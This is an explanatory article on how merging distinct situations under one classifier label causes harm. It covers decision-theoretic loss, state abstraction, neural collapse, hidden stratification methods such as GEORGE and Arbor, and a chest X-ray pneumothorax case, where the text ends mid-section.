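# Grouping different situations under one label in machine learning, and what it costs

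## What a label groups together, and when that costs something

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, messages or patient records, into categories. It learns from examples already labeled with the correct category. All inputs in a category then get the same treatment, which is usually what makes the program useful. The grouping does harm when one category includes situations that need different treatment.

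A camera system that watches an office building for fire might be trained on images labelled "smoke" or "no smoke". It would correctly report smoke both when someone burns toast in the kitchen and when the wiring behind a printer begins to smoulder. The right response is to clear the floor and call the fire brigade for the wiring, but to do nothing about the toast. Because the system has a single category for both events, it has to respond to them in the same way. Designers of systems that read X-rays, rank patients for extra care, moderate posts or steer cars also have to choose how much to group under one label.

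### Labels, scores and thresholds

A label is the category name that a model learns to predict for an example. It comes from a person, a rule or a recorded action. The label scheme is the full list of labels a system may use, with the rules for applying them. The office building's scheme has two labels. A subclass is a distinct kind of case that falls under a label but has no name of its own in the scheme. Toast smoke and wiring smoke are subclasses of "smoke". "Smoke" is a merged label in this example because its subclasses call for different treatment.

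Most modern classifiers first turn an input, such as a camera image, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Inputs that the model treats as alike have embeddings that are close together. The model uses the embedding to compute a score, say 0.83 for "smoke", and the system puts the input in the category if the score is above a threshold that the designers choose. Steam from a kettle that scores above the threshold is a false positive, a case the system puts in a category to which it does not belong. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system finds, so a camera that catches 90 of 100 real instances of smoke has a sensitivity of 90%. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity or leaves it unchanged, but usually adds false positives. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a model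 scores a random true case above a random non-case. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

All of these measures take the label as given. If the camera system scores every smoky image above every clear one, its AUC is 1.0, even if toast and wiring receive identical scores. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which examines tools for diagnosing appendicitis in children, makes the related criticism that AUC is the dominant measure in the field but by itself provides very little information about what would happen if doctors used the model. The review separates a model's ability to rank patients from the choice of cut point at which a prediction leads to a scan or an operation.

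### Why a classifier has to ignore differences

A good system ignores some differences. No two images of smoke have the same pixels, and a program that treated each image as unique could not apply anything it had learned to the next one. In *To Cognize is to Categorize*, Stevan Harnad (2005) describes categorisation as giving the same output to the same kind of input, rather than to exactly the same input. He illustrates the alternative with Funes, a character in a Borges story who forgets nothing after a fall from a horse. Funes cannot understand why people use the same name for a dog from one moment to the next, even though its position has changed. Funes can still speak, but Harnad argues that a man who really could not ignore differences would be unable to, because every word groups things together.

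The inputs alone do not determine which differences to ignore. Harnad borrows a demonstration from Satosi Watanabe, in which a duckling, a swan chick and another duckling stand in a row. The ducklings are both yellow and the swan chick is not, but the first duckling and the swan chick share the feature of being to the left of the last duckling. If every possible feature is counted and weighted equally, the swan chick shares as many features with each duckling as the ducklings share with each other. Any grouping therefore depends on a prior choice about which features count, and for Harnad that choice depends on the alternatives one needs to tell apart. Grey haze may be all a system needs to tell "smoke" from "no smoke", but it needs something else, perhaps the place where the haze starts, to tell burning toast from burning wiring.

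So one cannot call a grouping good or bad until one knows what somebody will do with it.

### The cost of merging

Merging costs nothing if the same action is best for every situation in the group. Burnt toast and burnt bacon can share a label indefinitely, since nobody would respond to them differently. Where the best actions differ, the cost of merging is the extra expected loss from having to act the same way on situations that could have been told apart:

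cost of merging = minₐ Σᵢ pᵢ L(a, i) − Σᵢ pᵢ minₐ L(a, i)

Here *i* indexes the situations inside the label, pᵢ is the share of cases in situation *i*, and L(a, i) is the loss from taking action *a* in situation *i*. The left-hand term is the average loss under the best single action for the whole group, and the right-hand term is the average loss under the best action for each situation.

Suppose 95% of the smoke in the building is harmless and 5% is dangerous. Ignoring harmless smoke costs 0 and ignoring dangerous smoke costs 100. Sending someone to deal with the smoke costs 2 in either case.

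| Policy | Loss, harmless (95%) | Loss, dangerous (5%) | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ignore | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| Always act | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tell the two apart, act only on danger | 0 | 2 | 0.1 |

If the two situations share one label, the best policy is always to act, which gives an average loss of 2 per case. If they are told apart, the average loss falls to 0.1. Merging them therefore adds 1.9 per case, all of it from needless trips to the kitchen.

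The mix of cases changes both the size of this loss and who bears it. If only 1% of the smoke is dangerous, always ignoring it gives an average loss of 1 and always acting still gives 2, so the best single policy is to ignore all smoke. Telling the cases apart would reduce the loss to 0.02, so merging them adds 0.98. That is about half the earlier figure, but the whole loss now falls on the rare dangerous cases, which get no response. The average loss does not show who bears it. Similarly, a good overall accuracy score can hide large differences in a model's accuracy between unlabelled subclasses, a problem researchers call hidden stratification.

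Decision theorists call this quantity the expected value of perfect information, the most that a decision-maker should pay to learn which situation holds before acting. It is never negative, because the decision-maker can ignore what they learn. In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell proved a more general result that if one source of information is a blurred version of another, a decision-maker who uses both optimally does at least as well with the sharper source, whatever the decision. Taken alone, this result would favour splitting labels ever more finely.

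The case against endless splitting is that evidence is costly and limited, a problem health economists have had to deal with directly. Their version of the formula, the expected value of individualised care, measures the benefit lost when treatment is chosen for the best expected outcome across the population rather than for the individual patient. *The Role of the Expected Value of Individualized Care in Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* applies the measure to glaucoma treatment and concludes that it is most informative when it is close to zero. A single policy for everyone then loses almost nothing, so there is little reason to look for subgroups. A high value is harder to interpret because its implications depend on the kind of patient characteristic behind it.

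The value of separating groups can be high. *Individualized Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* cites a comparison of two clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks in which the extra cost per unit of health gained varied up to sixteenfold with patients' age and the part of the heart affected. Olchanski, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the value of individualized information*, point out that care can be wasteful or even harmful for patients at some levels of risk while the overall results look favourable. But *Individualized Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* also warns that past a certain point, finer groups and limited evidence add too much uncertainty to help with a decision. The same holds for a label scheme. A fire alarm trained on forty kinds of smoke, with a dozen images of each, would probably work worse than one trained on two kinds with thousands of images each.

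### When the input does not contain the difference

The formula assumes that the input contains all the information needed to tell the situations apart. Often it contains only some of that information, and then the saving is smaller.

In the building where 5% of smoke is dangerous, suppose the image contains a cue that correctly identifies both harmless and dangerous smoke 90% of the time. The best policy is to act only when the cue indicates danger. Acting on 14% of cases adds 0.28 to the average loss. Missed dangerous cases make up 0.5% of the total and, at a loss of 100 each, add another 0.5. The average loss is 0.78, so splitting the label saves 1.22 instead of 1.9.

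A cue that is right only 70% of the time gives no benefit. About 2.2% of the cases it marks as harmless are still dangerous, and ignoring smoke is better than acting only when the chance of danger is below 2%. At 2%, the expected loss from ignoring it (100 times the chance) equals the loss from acting. The best policy is therefore to act every time, as under the single label. The cue still carries information, but that information has no value here because it never changes the decision.

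If the camera records the same grey haze for toast and for wiring, no new label will help, and the owners need a heat sensor. But people can easily conclude this too early. Harnad describes how expert sorters learn to tell the sex of newborn chicks only after years of supervised practice, and how people had supposed the difference was impossible to put into words. Irving Biederman analysed images of the chicks by computer, found the features that separated males from females, and taught them to novices, who soon sorted at a level that normally takes months of training. If people or a model fail to tell two situations apart, that is only weak evidence that the input lacks the information needed to do so.

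### Decisions that follow one another

Each case so far has ended with a single action. Many systems take a sequence of actions, and for them the test for a harmless merge is stricter. The relevant theory comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward which action to take in each state of its surroundings. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. State abstraction means merging states so that the program treats several of them as one.

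The strictest kind of merge is bisimulation. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines two states as bisimilar when every action brings the same immediate reward in both and leads to the same groups of states with the same probabilities. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a merge that tracks where the dishes are and how dirty they are but ignores the wallpaper.

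*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) gives one framework for bisimulation and four looser kinds of merge. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a sequence of choices. Li, Walsh and Littman restate the results in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. They consider planning, which computes a policy from a known model of the merged states, and Q-learning, a standard method that estimates from experience how much each action will earn in the long run.

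| What merged states must have in common | Planning over merged states | Q-learning over merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions (bisimulation) | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy |
| The value of every action, under every policy | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy |
| The value of every action, under the best policy | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy |
| The best action and its value | Finds a best policy | Estimates may never settle, but the policy they imply is a best one |
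| The best action only | Can give a worse policy | Can settle on a worse policy |

The bottom row is surprising because, for a single decision, it was enough that the same action was best everywhere in the group. A small example shows what goes wrong. A robot in a corridor can go left to room A, which loses it 2 points, or right to room B, which loses it 1. In both rooms the best action is to open a box, which holds 10 points in A and 1 in B. Going left is better, with a net gain of 8 points against 0. Suppose we merge the two rooms because the best action is the same in both. The merged room has a single value, some blend of 10 and 1, and from the corridor both directions seem to lead to it. The robot therefore goes right, because that loses fewer points.

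The merge did no damage inside the rooms, but it interfered with the earlier choice of which room to enter, because that choice depended on how much the rooms were worth. The robot can still follow the policy "go left, then open the box", and Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search policies directly may still work. Planning and value learning fail because they use the blended value. The researchers show the same failure in a small grid world with four variables. Merging by best action alone kept only the horizontal position, and planning with it gave an inferior policy. When the merge also required equal value, it kept the vertical position too, which was enough to avoid the failure.

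These guarantees apply to exact merges, which are rare in practice. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) studies approximate merging because exact methods cannot merge anything in environments where no two situations are fully alike. Most labels in use are approximate merges, and usually no one has worked out the loss.

### Where a distinction gets lost

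A system can lose a distinction in its label scheme, in the way people or software record the labels, in the model's internal representation, or in the rule that turns an output into an action.

The label scheme is the most visible of these places. Nobody gave the fire camera a label for dangerous smoke, so it cannot report any. Some loss here is unavoidable. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) study classification systems from disease codes to racial categories under apartheid, and write that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They regard this as inescapable and not inherently bad, but as an ethical choice and therefore dangerous. A finer scheme does not end the argument. In 1997 the United States government decided to let people choose several racial categories in its official data. Multiracial families had marched for the change, but many African-American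 and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed it because they feared losing distinctions on which policy depended.

Even when a labelling scheme makes the right distinctions, the recorded labels can miss them. Suppose the building's owners add the label "dangerous smoke" and assign it using the log of alarm-button presses. The log is a proxy label, something easy to record that stands in for what one wants to predict. If a cleaner notices the smouldering printer and unplugs it without pressing the button, the log has no entry and the image enters the training data as harmless.

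The model's embeddings of toast and wiring may be so close together that no later step can separate them. Researchers call it excessive invariance when a model's output stays the same even though the input has changed in a way that matters to people.

The last place a distinction can be lost is the action rule. A model may give separate, accurate scores for harmless and dangerous smoke, while the software that uses those scores sounds the same siren whenever either one passes 0.8. Fixing this takes a few lines of code. Fixing a gap in the label scheme usually requires relabelling at least some of the examples, and fixing a gap in the recording may require collecting information that nobody kept. So it matters where the distinction was lost, even when the harm looks the same from outside.

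### Merged labels, mistakes and noise

Some classifier failures do not come from merging. When the fire camera reports kettle steam as smoke, it makes an ordinary mistake, because the right label, "no smoke", was available. A test against correctly labelled images will expose that error. When the camera reports smouldering wiring as "smoke", the same test counts the answer as correct, because "smoke" is the correct label under the scheme.

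Random label noise differs from both merged labels and failures of recording. A tired annotator might mislabel three images in a hundred at random. Given enough examples, such errors tend to cancel out, and a model can learn a rule more accurate than its training labels. More examples don't fix a merged label, because each new image of burning wiring is also labeled "smoke". Errors with a pattern, such as labeling every faint plume "no smoke", count as failures of recording.

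Real cases mix these causes. A model may miss faint electrical smoke more often than thick kitchen smoke, which is a mistake under the existing scheme. But it may do so because nobody had named electrical smoke, so nobody noticed how few examples of it were in the training set. One way to separate the causes is to imagine that the system predicts every label exactly as the scheme's rules require. This removes ordinary mistakes and the effects of noise, so any remaining harm comes from the grouping, the action rule, or facts missing from the input.

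## What a model learns about differences its labels leave out

Suppose the owners of the office building now want their fire camera, which was trained only on the labels "smoke" and "no smoke", to distinguish burning toast from burning wiring. If the network's embeddings still separate the two kinds of smoke, the owners can relabel a few hundred images and train a small classifier on top of the existing network. If the embeddings mix the two kinds together, they probably have to retrain the network itself. Researchers test whether embeddings keep such differences by taking datasets with detailed labels, training a network on only the broader labels, and checking whether its embeddings still separate the detailed classes.

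### What the training loss rewards

Most classifiers learn by minimising a quantity called cross-entropy. For each training image the model spreads a total probability of 1 over the available labels, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct one:

loss = −ln p(correct label)

If a network assigns a probability of 0.9 to "smoke" for an image of smoke from wiring, the loss is 0.105. The loss is the same if it assigns that probability for an image of smoke from toast. The formula has no term for the kind of smoke, so a network that gives both images the same embedding can reach as low a loss as one that gives them different embeddings.

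Training can also push the embeddings of the two kinds of smoke together. The last layer computes a score for each label by multiplying the embedding by that label's list of weights. Even after the network classifies every training image correctly, the loss stays above zero because no probability reaches 1, so further training keeps raising the correct label's score. Since both kinds of smoke share a label, this moves their embeddings in much the same direction. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) reviews proofs about a simplified model in which the embeddings can move freely, whatever the images look like. In that model, the best solution puts the embeddings of all examples with the same label at a single point.

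Real networks can come close to this. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 models from three families of network on seven standard image datasets. They kept training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images, for 350 passes through the data in most cases. The embeddings of each class moved closer to the class average, and the averages moved to positions equally far from the centre and as far from one another as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two averages approaches −1/(C−1), so two classes end up opposite each other, three form an equilateral triangle and four form a tetrahedron. The network then in effect assigns each image to the class whose average is nearest. They named this pattern neural collapse.

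Full collapse would remove both the differences between examples that share a label and the information about which labels resemble each other. The average embeddings for each label would all be equally far apart, so "cat" would be no closer to "dog" than to "truck".

Researchers disagree about how far this happens and whether it is a good thing. Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy on new images and resistance to tampering improved while collapse progressed. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) argues that such embeddings discard information needed for other tasks, such as outlining objects or filling in missing parts of an image. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) reports that the collapse did not carry over to test images. In several settings, stronger collapse on the training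 images coincided with worse results on new images or new tasks.

*Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) cites studies that observed collapse in layers before the last one, and one that defined a version of it for large language models. Long training tends to lead to collapse, but many networks stop well short of it. *The Sign Code* (2026) measured simple networks after 80 passes through a dataset of house-number photographs, and in most of them the scatter within classes was still larger than the scatter between classes.

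### Subclasses that survive a merged label

A network can retain distinctions its labels leave out even when it has collapsed by the usual measures, meaning that its embeddings form one tight cluster per label. Yang and colleagues merged the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, into five pairs, so that one label covered airplanes and dogs and another covered cats and ships. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on the merged labels until it made no errors on the training images, and confirmed that its embeddings had formed five tight clusters.

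Each cluster contained two smaller ones, which matched the original categories. To measure how well they matched, the researchers compressed the embeddings to two dimensions, split each of the five clusters into two groups automatically, and trained a simple classifier on the ten groups. It reached more than 93% accuracy on the original ten-category test, about as good as the same network trained with all ten labels. The researchers did help the grouping step by setting it to look for two groups per label and by matching groups to category names in whatever way gave the highest score.

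The order in which the embeddings changed during training helps explain the result. The ten original categories appeared early, and the embeddings moved towards five clusters later. This shift shrank the differences between airplanes and dogs but didn't erase them, even after 1,000 passes through the data.

But airplanes and dogs are an unusual pair to merge, and the result was weaker with more natural groupings. The researchers trained the same type of network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories in 20 official groups such as "aquatic mammals". In one vehicle group, the network separated buses, pickup trucks and trains from bicycles and motorcycles, but it mixed bicycles with motorcycles. It also mixed crabs with lobsters. When the researchers put the 100 categories into 20 random groups instead, the network separated the categories within each group much better.

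Yang and colleagues found the hidden structure in two families of network but not in a third, VGG, and some training settings preserved it more strongly than others. So the owners of the fire camera could not assume that their network represented toast and wiring differently. They would have to label a sample of each and check.

### GEORGE: finding hidden subclasses and training on the worst one

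In the experiment with merged pairs, the subclasses were known, but in practice nobody may know which ones exist. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) presents GEORGE, a method intended to reduce hidden stratification without any subclass labels. The work was prompted partly by findings on chest X-rays, which the next section covers.

GEORGE first trains an ordinary network on the coarse labels. Then, for each label, it compresses the embeddings of the training images and sorts them into clusters. Standard clustering methods tended to miss small clusters, which are often the rare subclasses of most concern, so GEORGE deliberately splits the data too finely and then discards clusters that look spurious. It sets the number of clusters automatically.

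The clusters then serve as stand-ins for the missing subclass labels. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a subclass that makes up 1% of the data has little influence. GEORGE trains a second network with a different objective:

minimise over models: max_g (average loss in cluster g)

At each point in training, the cluster with the highest average loss determines the objective, however few images it contains. This approach, group distributionally robust optimisation, already existed for datasets with known groups. GEORGE applies it to estimated groups, and also uses the worst cluster's accuracy to choose which version of the network to keep.

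The researchers tried it on four image datasets. In Waterbirds, the label is whether a bird is a land or water species, and 95% of the birds appear against their usual background, so the hard subclasses are land birds on water and water birds on land. In CelebA, the label is whether a celebrity's hair is blond, and only 6% of the blond faces are men. In a modified set of handwritten digits, the label is whether a digit is below 5, and 95% of the 8s have been removed. In ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, the label is whether a lesion is malignant. About half of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify.

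| Dataset and measure | Worst subclass, ordinary training | Worst subclass, GEORGE | Overall, ordinary training | Overall, GEORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, accuracy | 63.3% | 76.2% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| CelebA, accuracy | 40.3% | 53.7% | 95.7% | 94.6% |
| Digits with few 8s, accuracy | 93.9% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| ISIC, benign images without a patch, AUC | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.957 | 0.927 |
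| ISIC, lesions that needed a biopsy, AUC | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.957 | 0.927 |

The gains were about 13 points on Waterbirds and CelebA, 2 on the digits and none on the medical dataset. Sohoni and colleagues also report a gain of up to 22 points on Waterbirds, using a validation set in which the rare subclasses were more common than in training. This made the worst cluster easier to measure.

Poor clusters lowered GEORGE's accuracy on CelebA. One cluster included 88% of the blond men, but only 14% of the images in it were of blond men, so most of the extra weight in the second network's training went to images of other people. GEORGE reached 53.7% accuracy on its worst subclass, compared with 89.3% for a network trained with the true subclass labels. When the researchers instead clustered embeddings from BiT, a network already trained on a very large image collection, the matching cluster was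 93% blond men and worst-subclass accuracy rose to 87.3%. But BiT embeddings did worse than the original ones on the other datasets, and the researchers had no automatic way to choose between the two.

On ISIC, the clusters were useful even though retraining was not. In 70% of the runs, GEORGE split the patch-free benign images into two groups that nobody had specified. In one group, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, while in every other cluster fewer than 7% had. The ordinary network had an AUC of 0.957 overall but only 0.875 on the biopsied lesions. A clinic that chose its threshold from the overall figure could therefore get much lower sensitivity on difficult cases than it expected.

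There is a mathematical reason to expect clustering to find subclasses on which a model does badly. If two subclasses with the same label had identical distributions of embeddings, the model would be equally accurate on both. So if its accuracy differs, the distributions must differ to some degree.

The argument does not guarantee that embeddings separate two groups when the model is equally accurate on both. If a camera correctly reports "smoke" for every image of toast and every image of wiring, its embeddings may or may not separate the two. Even if GEORGE found both clusters, the retrained camera would still report only "smoke", because the method makes a model better at assigning the existing labels. To reduce the harm from merging, somebody also has to look at the clusters, decide that one of them needs a different response, and add a label for it.

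### When the label exists but the model ignores the difference

Networks can also discard differences that their labels do name. Researchers describe this failure with two functions. O(x) is the category that people would assign to an image x, and C(x) is the category that the model assigns. Someone alters x to produce a new image x′. The model shows excessive invariance if

O(x′) ≠ O(x) but C(x′) = C(x)

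The more familiar kind of adversarial example is the reverse. A change that people would hardly notice leaves O the same but changes C.

Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues drew attention to excessive invariance in 2018, using networks that can run backwards, from an embedding to an image. They took the numbers in one picture's embedding that determined its class scores, combined them with all the other numbers from a second picture's embedding, and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked to people like the second picture but had the class scores of the first. Jacobsen and colleagues attributed this to the cross-entropy loss. Once a few features are enough to pick the right label, using the others does little to reduce the loss. They proposed adding a term to the loss to encourage the network to use more of the relevant features.

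In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues studied the problem using handwritten digits. They altered some images with an algorithm and 100 by hand, then asked people to label the results. Adding a stroke or two can turn a 3 into an 8, for example. When people saw a new digit, models trained to resist small changes were more likely than other models to give the original label.

*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on the same 100 hand-made images. A network with ordinary training agreed with the human labels 80% of the time, but only about 58% of the time after adversarial training. As intended, adversarial training raised accuracy on images with small hostile changes, from 0% to 88.9%. Accuracy on unaltered digits fell only slightly, from 99.9% to 96.2%.

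The side effect follows from how adversarial training works. The program takes a training image, searches for a small change that makes the network misclassify it, and trains the network to give the original label anyway. In this experiment, the program could change the brightness of every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method assumes that no change within this limit alters which digit people see. If a permitted change turns a 3 into something people read as an 8, the network wrongly learns to call it a 3.

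Rauter and colleagues tried to correct this by adding altered images to the training data. Ten people labelled 500 of them, and the most common answer became the label. Adversarial training that included these images produced 71% agreement with people on the hand-made set and 79% accuracy on small hostile changes. This was a better balance than adversarial training alone, though agreement remained below the original 80%. The labels mattered a great deal. When the researchers instead retrained the ordinary network with labels from the image-altering algorithm, its accuracy on normal digits dropped to 7.9%, worse than guessing at random among the ten digits.

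The label scheme here is adequate, since it contains both "3" and "8". The distinction is lost inside the network, so adding more labels is not an obvious remedy. These experiments used a small network on small grey images, so their percentages don't indicate how often current large models fail in this way.

### When finer labels help a coarse task

If a label scheme leaves out a distinction, the direct remedy is to add labels for it. This can help even when the final task needs only coarse labels. Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*. They first trained a network on ImageNet21k, a large collection of photographs whose 21,843 labels form a hierarchy, and then adjusted it for a separate task with 1,000 labels. They could make the first-stage labels coarser by moving up the hierarchy, while keeping the photographs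 the same.

| Labels in the first stage | Accuracy on the 1,000-label task |
|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.51% |
| 5,995 | 81.28% |
| 2,281 | 80.26% |
| 519 | 77.53% |
| 160 | 75.53% |
| 38 | 72.75% |
| No first stage on ImageNet21k | 77.91% |

The first stage used about ten times as many photographs as the 1,000-label task, but with only 519 labels, the extra photographs brought no improvement. The results in the lower rows are partly to be expected, because the network first learned a coarser scheme than the one it finally needed. Only the top three rows show finer labels helping with a coarser task.

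A second experiment better isolated the effect of the labels. The researchers used iNaturalist 2021, a collection of photographs of living things, and made the final task a choice among 11 broad groups. Both stages used the same photographs, so only the labels changed. The error fell as the biological categories became finer, up to roughly 1,000 categories, and then rose again. It was very high when every photograph had its own label.

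A later paper, *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024), offers an explanation using the example of cats and dogs. Most photographs of cats show the ears, and ear shape is usually enough to tell a cat from a dog. Each breed's fur is also a clue, but only in photographs of that breed. If there are *k* equally common breeds, each breed's feature appears about 1/*k* as often as the shared feature, and the parts of the network that detect it strengthen about *k* times more slowly. By the time the network has learned to use ears, the loss is already close to zero, so further training teaches it little else. The network then fails on a close-up that shows only fur. If the labels name the breeds, fur and ears are equally common within each label, and the network learns both.

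The researchers proved a version of this for a small two-layer network. With coarse labels, the network's error approaches zero on easy images but remains substantial on images without the shared feature, even after the longest practical training. With fine labels, its error approaches zero on both kinds of image. The proof assumes that the training set contains only easy images and no labelling errors, and the researchers acknowledge that it exaggerates the effect.

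This seems to conflict with the finding that a network trained on merged labels still separated airplanes from dogs. The results probably differ because airplanes and dogs share no feature that would identify their common label, so the network had to learn to recognise each. Yang and colleagues also assumed unrelated subclasses in their mathematical proof. People who design label schemes usually group things because they share a feature, such as the grey haze of all smoke. With labels like these, the network needs less information about what distinguishes the subclasses, which fits the mixing of bicycles with motorcycles.

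### What finer labels cost

The rising error on iNaturalist shows a drawback of finer labels. When examples are scarce, a finer scheme is harder to learn and to test. If the building's owners divide 4,800 images of smoke into 40 types and set aside a tenth for testing, they have an average of 12 test images per type, and a single mistake changes the measured accuracy for that type by about 8 points.

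Finer labels are also harder to assign consistently. Two people who agree that an image shows smoke may disagree about what is burning. Hong and colleagues found that finer labels did not necessarily help much when they were noisy, when subclasses had few examples, or when the labels divided images by features irrelevant to the final task. In their iNaturalist comparison, assigning detailed labels at random, roughly as annotators would if they were guessing, gave the worst results of all the labelling methods.

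A network can fit labels even when they mark no real difference. Yang and colleagues split each CIFAR-10 category into two at random and trained a network on the resulting labels. The embeddings first moved towards the ten real categories, then separated into 20 clusters later in training. Low training error on a detailed label scheme is therefore weak evidence that the details are real.

Automatic labels are cheaper, but they carry a similar risk. Hong and colleagues also generated fine labels by clustering embeddings from an existing image model. Clustering within each of the 11 broad groups worked much better than clustering the whole collection at once, which could put a bird and a fish under one label. Biological categories defined by people worked better than either method, provided there were more than about a hundred.

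### Arbor: types that never receive a fine label

Many projects mix detailed and coarse labels, often because they combine datasets from different sources. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Arbor*, examine a problem this creates. One dataset labels some ships "container ship". Another labels its ships only "cargo ship", and it includes bulk carriers, which the first dataset lacks. In the combined data, some container ships have a detailed label, but no bulk carrier does.

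The usual loss for a coarse label adds up the probabilities of all the types under it:

loss = −ln (p(container ship) + p(bulk carrier) + …)

When a photograph of a bulk carrier is labeled only "cargo ship", the loss is the same however the model divides the probability among types of cargo ship. Other photographs are labeled "container ship", but none are labeled "bulk carrier", so the model learns to call bulk carriers container ships. The usual loss is correct only if every type of cargo ship is equally likely to be labeled just "cargo ship".

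Arbor adds an option that means "cargo ship, type unknown", and changes the loss for photographs with only the coarse label:

loss = −ln (p(unknown type) + q × p(all known types))

Here *q* is an estimate of how often a known type receives only the coarse label. If *q* is 0.9, the loss is 0.105 when the model calls a bulk carrier a container ship with certainty, and zero when it chooses "unknown type" with certainty. A container ship with a fine label has the opposite effect, because its loss depends only on the probability the model gives to "container ship".

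The best way to divide probability between the options depends on *c*, the chance that a photograph with that appearance has only the coarse label. The ideal probability of "unknown type" is (c − q)/(1 − q), or zero if that is negative. This gives 0 for typical container ships (*c* = 0.9), 0.5 for a photograph with *c* = 0.95, and 1 for bulk carriers (*c* = 1). Statisticians already used an equivalent correction after training, and Arbor's contribution is to include it in training.

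To test the method, Mohammad and Younis removed the fine labels from 90% of the images and from every image of one type in each broader category. They then measured how often each method assigned images of these unnamed types to the right broader category without naming a wrong type.

| Method | Cars | Birds | Aircraft | iNaturalist 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of seven classifiers that use a label hierarchy | 14% | 17% | 17% | 35% |
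| Equal probability for all types under a coarse label | 39% | 24% | 42% | 46% |
| Hierarchical novelty detection, an earlier method | 68% | 45% | 57% | 43% |
| Correction after training | 77% | 68% | 78% | not tested |
| Arbor | 85% | 76% | 83% | 68% |

Without the "unknown type" option, the same system succeeded on at most 3% of these images. Mohammad and Younis report that Arbor's ability to tell the known types apart was within 1.6 points of the best alternative on cars, birds and aircraft, but 5.3 points lower on iNaturalist 2019. Arbor also answered "unknown type" more often when the type was known. Its rate of exact answers for known types was 4.6 to 16.5 points below that of the best ordinary classifier, depending on the dataset.

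All the systems in this comparison used embeddings from DINOv2, a network that others had trained on images without labels. They left that network unchanged, so coarse labels could not erase distinctions from it. This setup resembles GEORGE's successful use of BiT embeddings on CelebA and differs from the earlier experiments, in which researchers trained a whole network on merged labels. Neural collapse in the final classifier is less of a worry when a system keeps a general-purpose network fixed, because the original embeddings remain available. It is still necessary to check whether those embeddings separate toast from wiring.

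Arbor does not identify the unnamed types. If two types under "cargo ship" never receive fine labels, a model can learn only their combined probability from the data. Arbor also assumes that the chance of a coarse label depends on the type of object and not on the particular image. It confused known types that often lacked fine labels with unnamed ones. In a test where some types had fine labels more often than others, Arbor gave only the broader category for 68–80% of images from the third of known types with the fewest fine labels, compared with 7–43% for the third with the most.

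Human labelling habits can make the assumption false. Some photographs on iNaturalist are labelled only with a genus, the biological rank above species, possibly because the picture was too poor for anyone to identify the species. A system trained on those labels may learn to detect bad photographs instead of unnamed species. With these naturally coarse labels, Arbor recognised 49% of the unnamed species and hierarchical novelty detection recognised 56%.

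## Chest X-rays: treated and untreated collapsed lungs under one label

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, happens when air gets between the lung and the chest wall and keeps the lung from expanding fully. *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology* lists injury, infection and medical procedures among the causes, though some cases arise spontaneously. Doctors may only monitor a small pneumothorax, but they often treat a larger one with a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out. In the most dangerous form, tension pneumothorax, trapped air pushes the heart towards the other lung, and without treatment the patient's breathing and circulation can fail.

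Doctors usually diagnose a collapsed lung from a chest X-ray, which also shows any drain. A drain generally means somebody has already found and treated the collapse. If there is no drain, the X-ray may be the first evidence of it.

Whether a collapsed lung has been treated matters most before a radiologist has read the film. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, measured how long reports took at a Munich hospital. The average was 1 hour 30 minutes for films with a pneumothorax and 1 hour 40 minutes for films without one, although an experienced radiologist needs only a minute or two to read each. Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018), in *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, trained networks to pick out likely cases so that radiologists could read those films first. For that purpose, the label "pneumothorax"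 merges untreated patients, who should go to the top of the list, with treated patients, who usually don't need to.

### A model that did worst on untreated patients

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues introduced the term hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), with the pneumothorax label as their main example. They used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal films from 30,805 patients. The films came from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center in the United States, according to Zech, Badgeley and colleagues in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Software assigned labels for 14 conditions, including pneumothorax, from the radiologists' reports, but no label records whether the patient had a chest drain.

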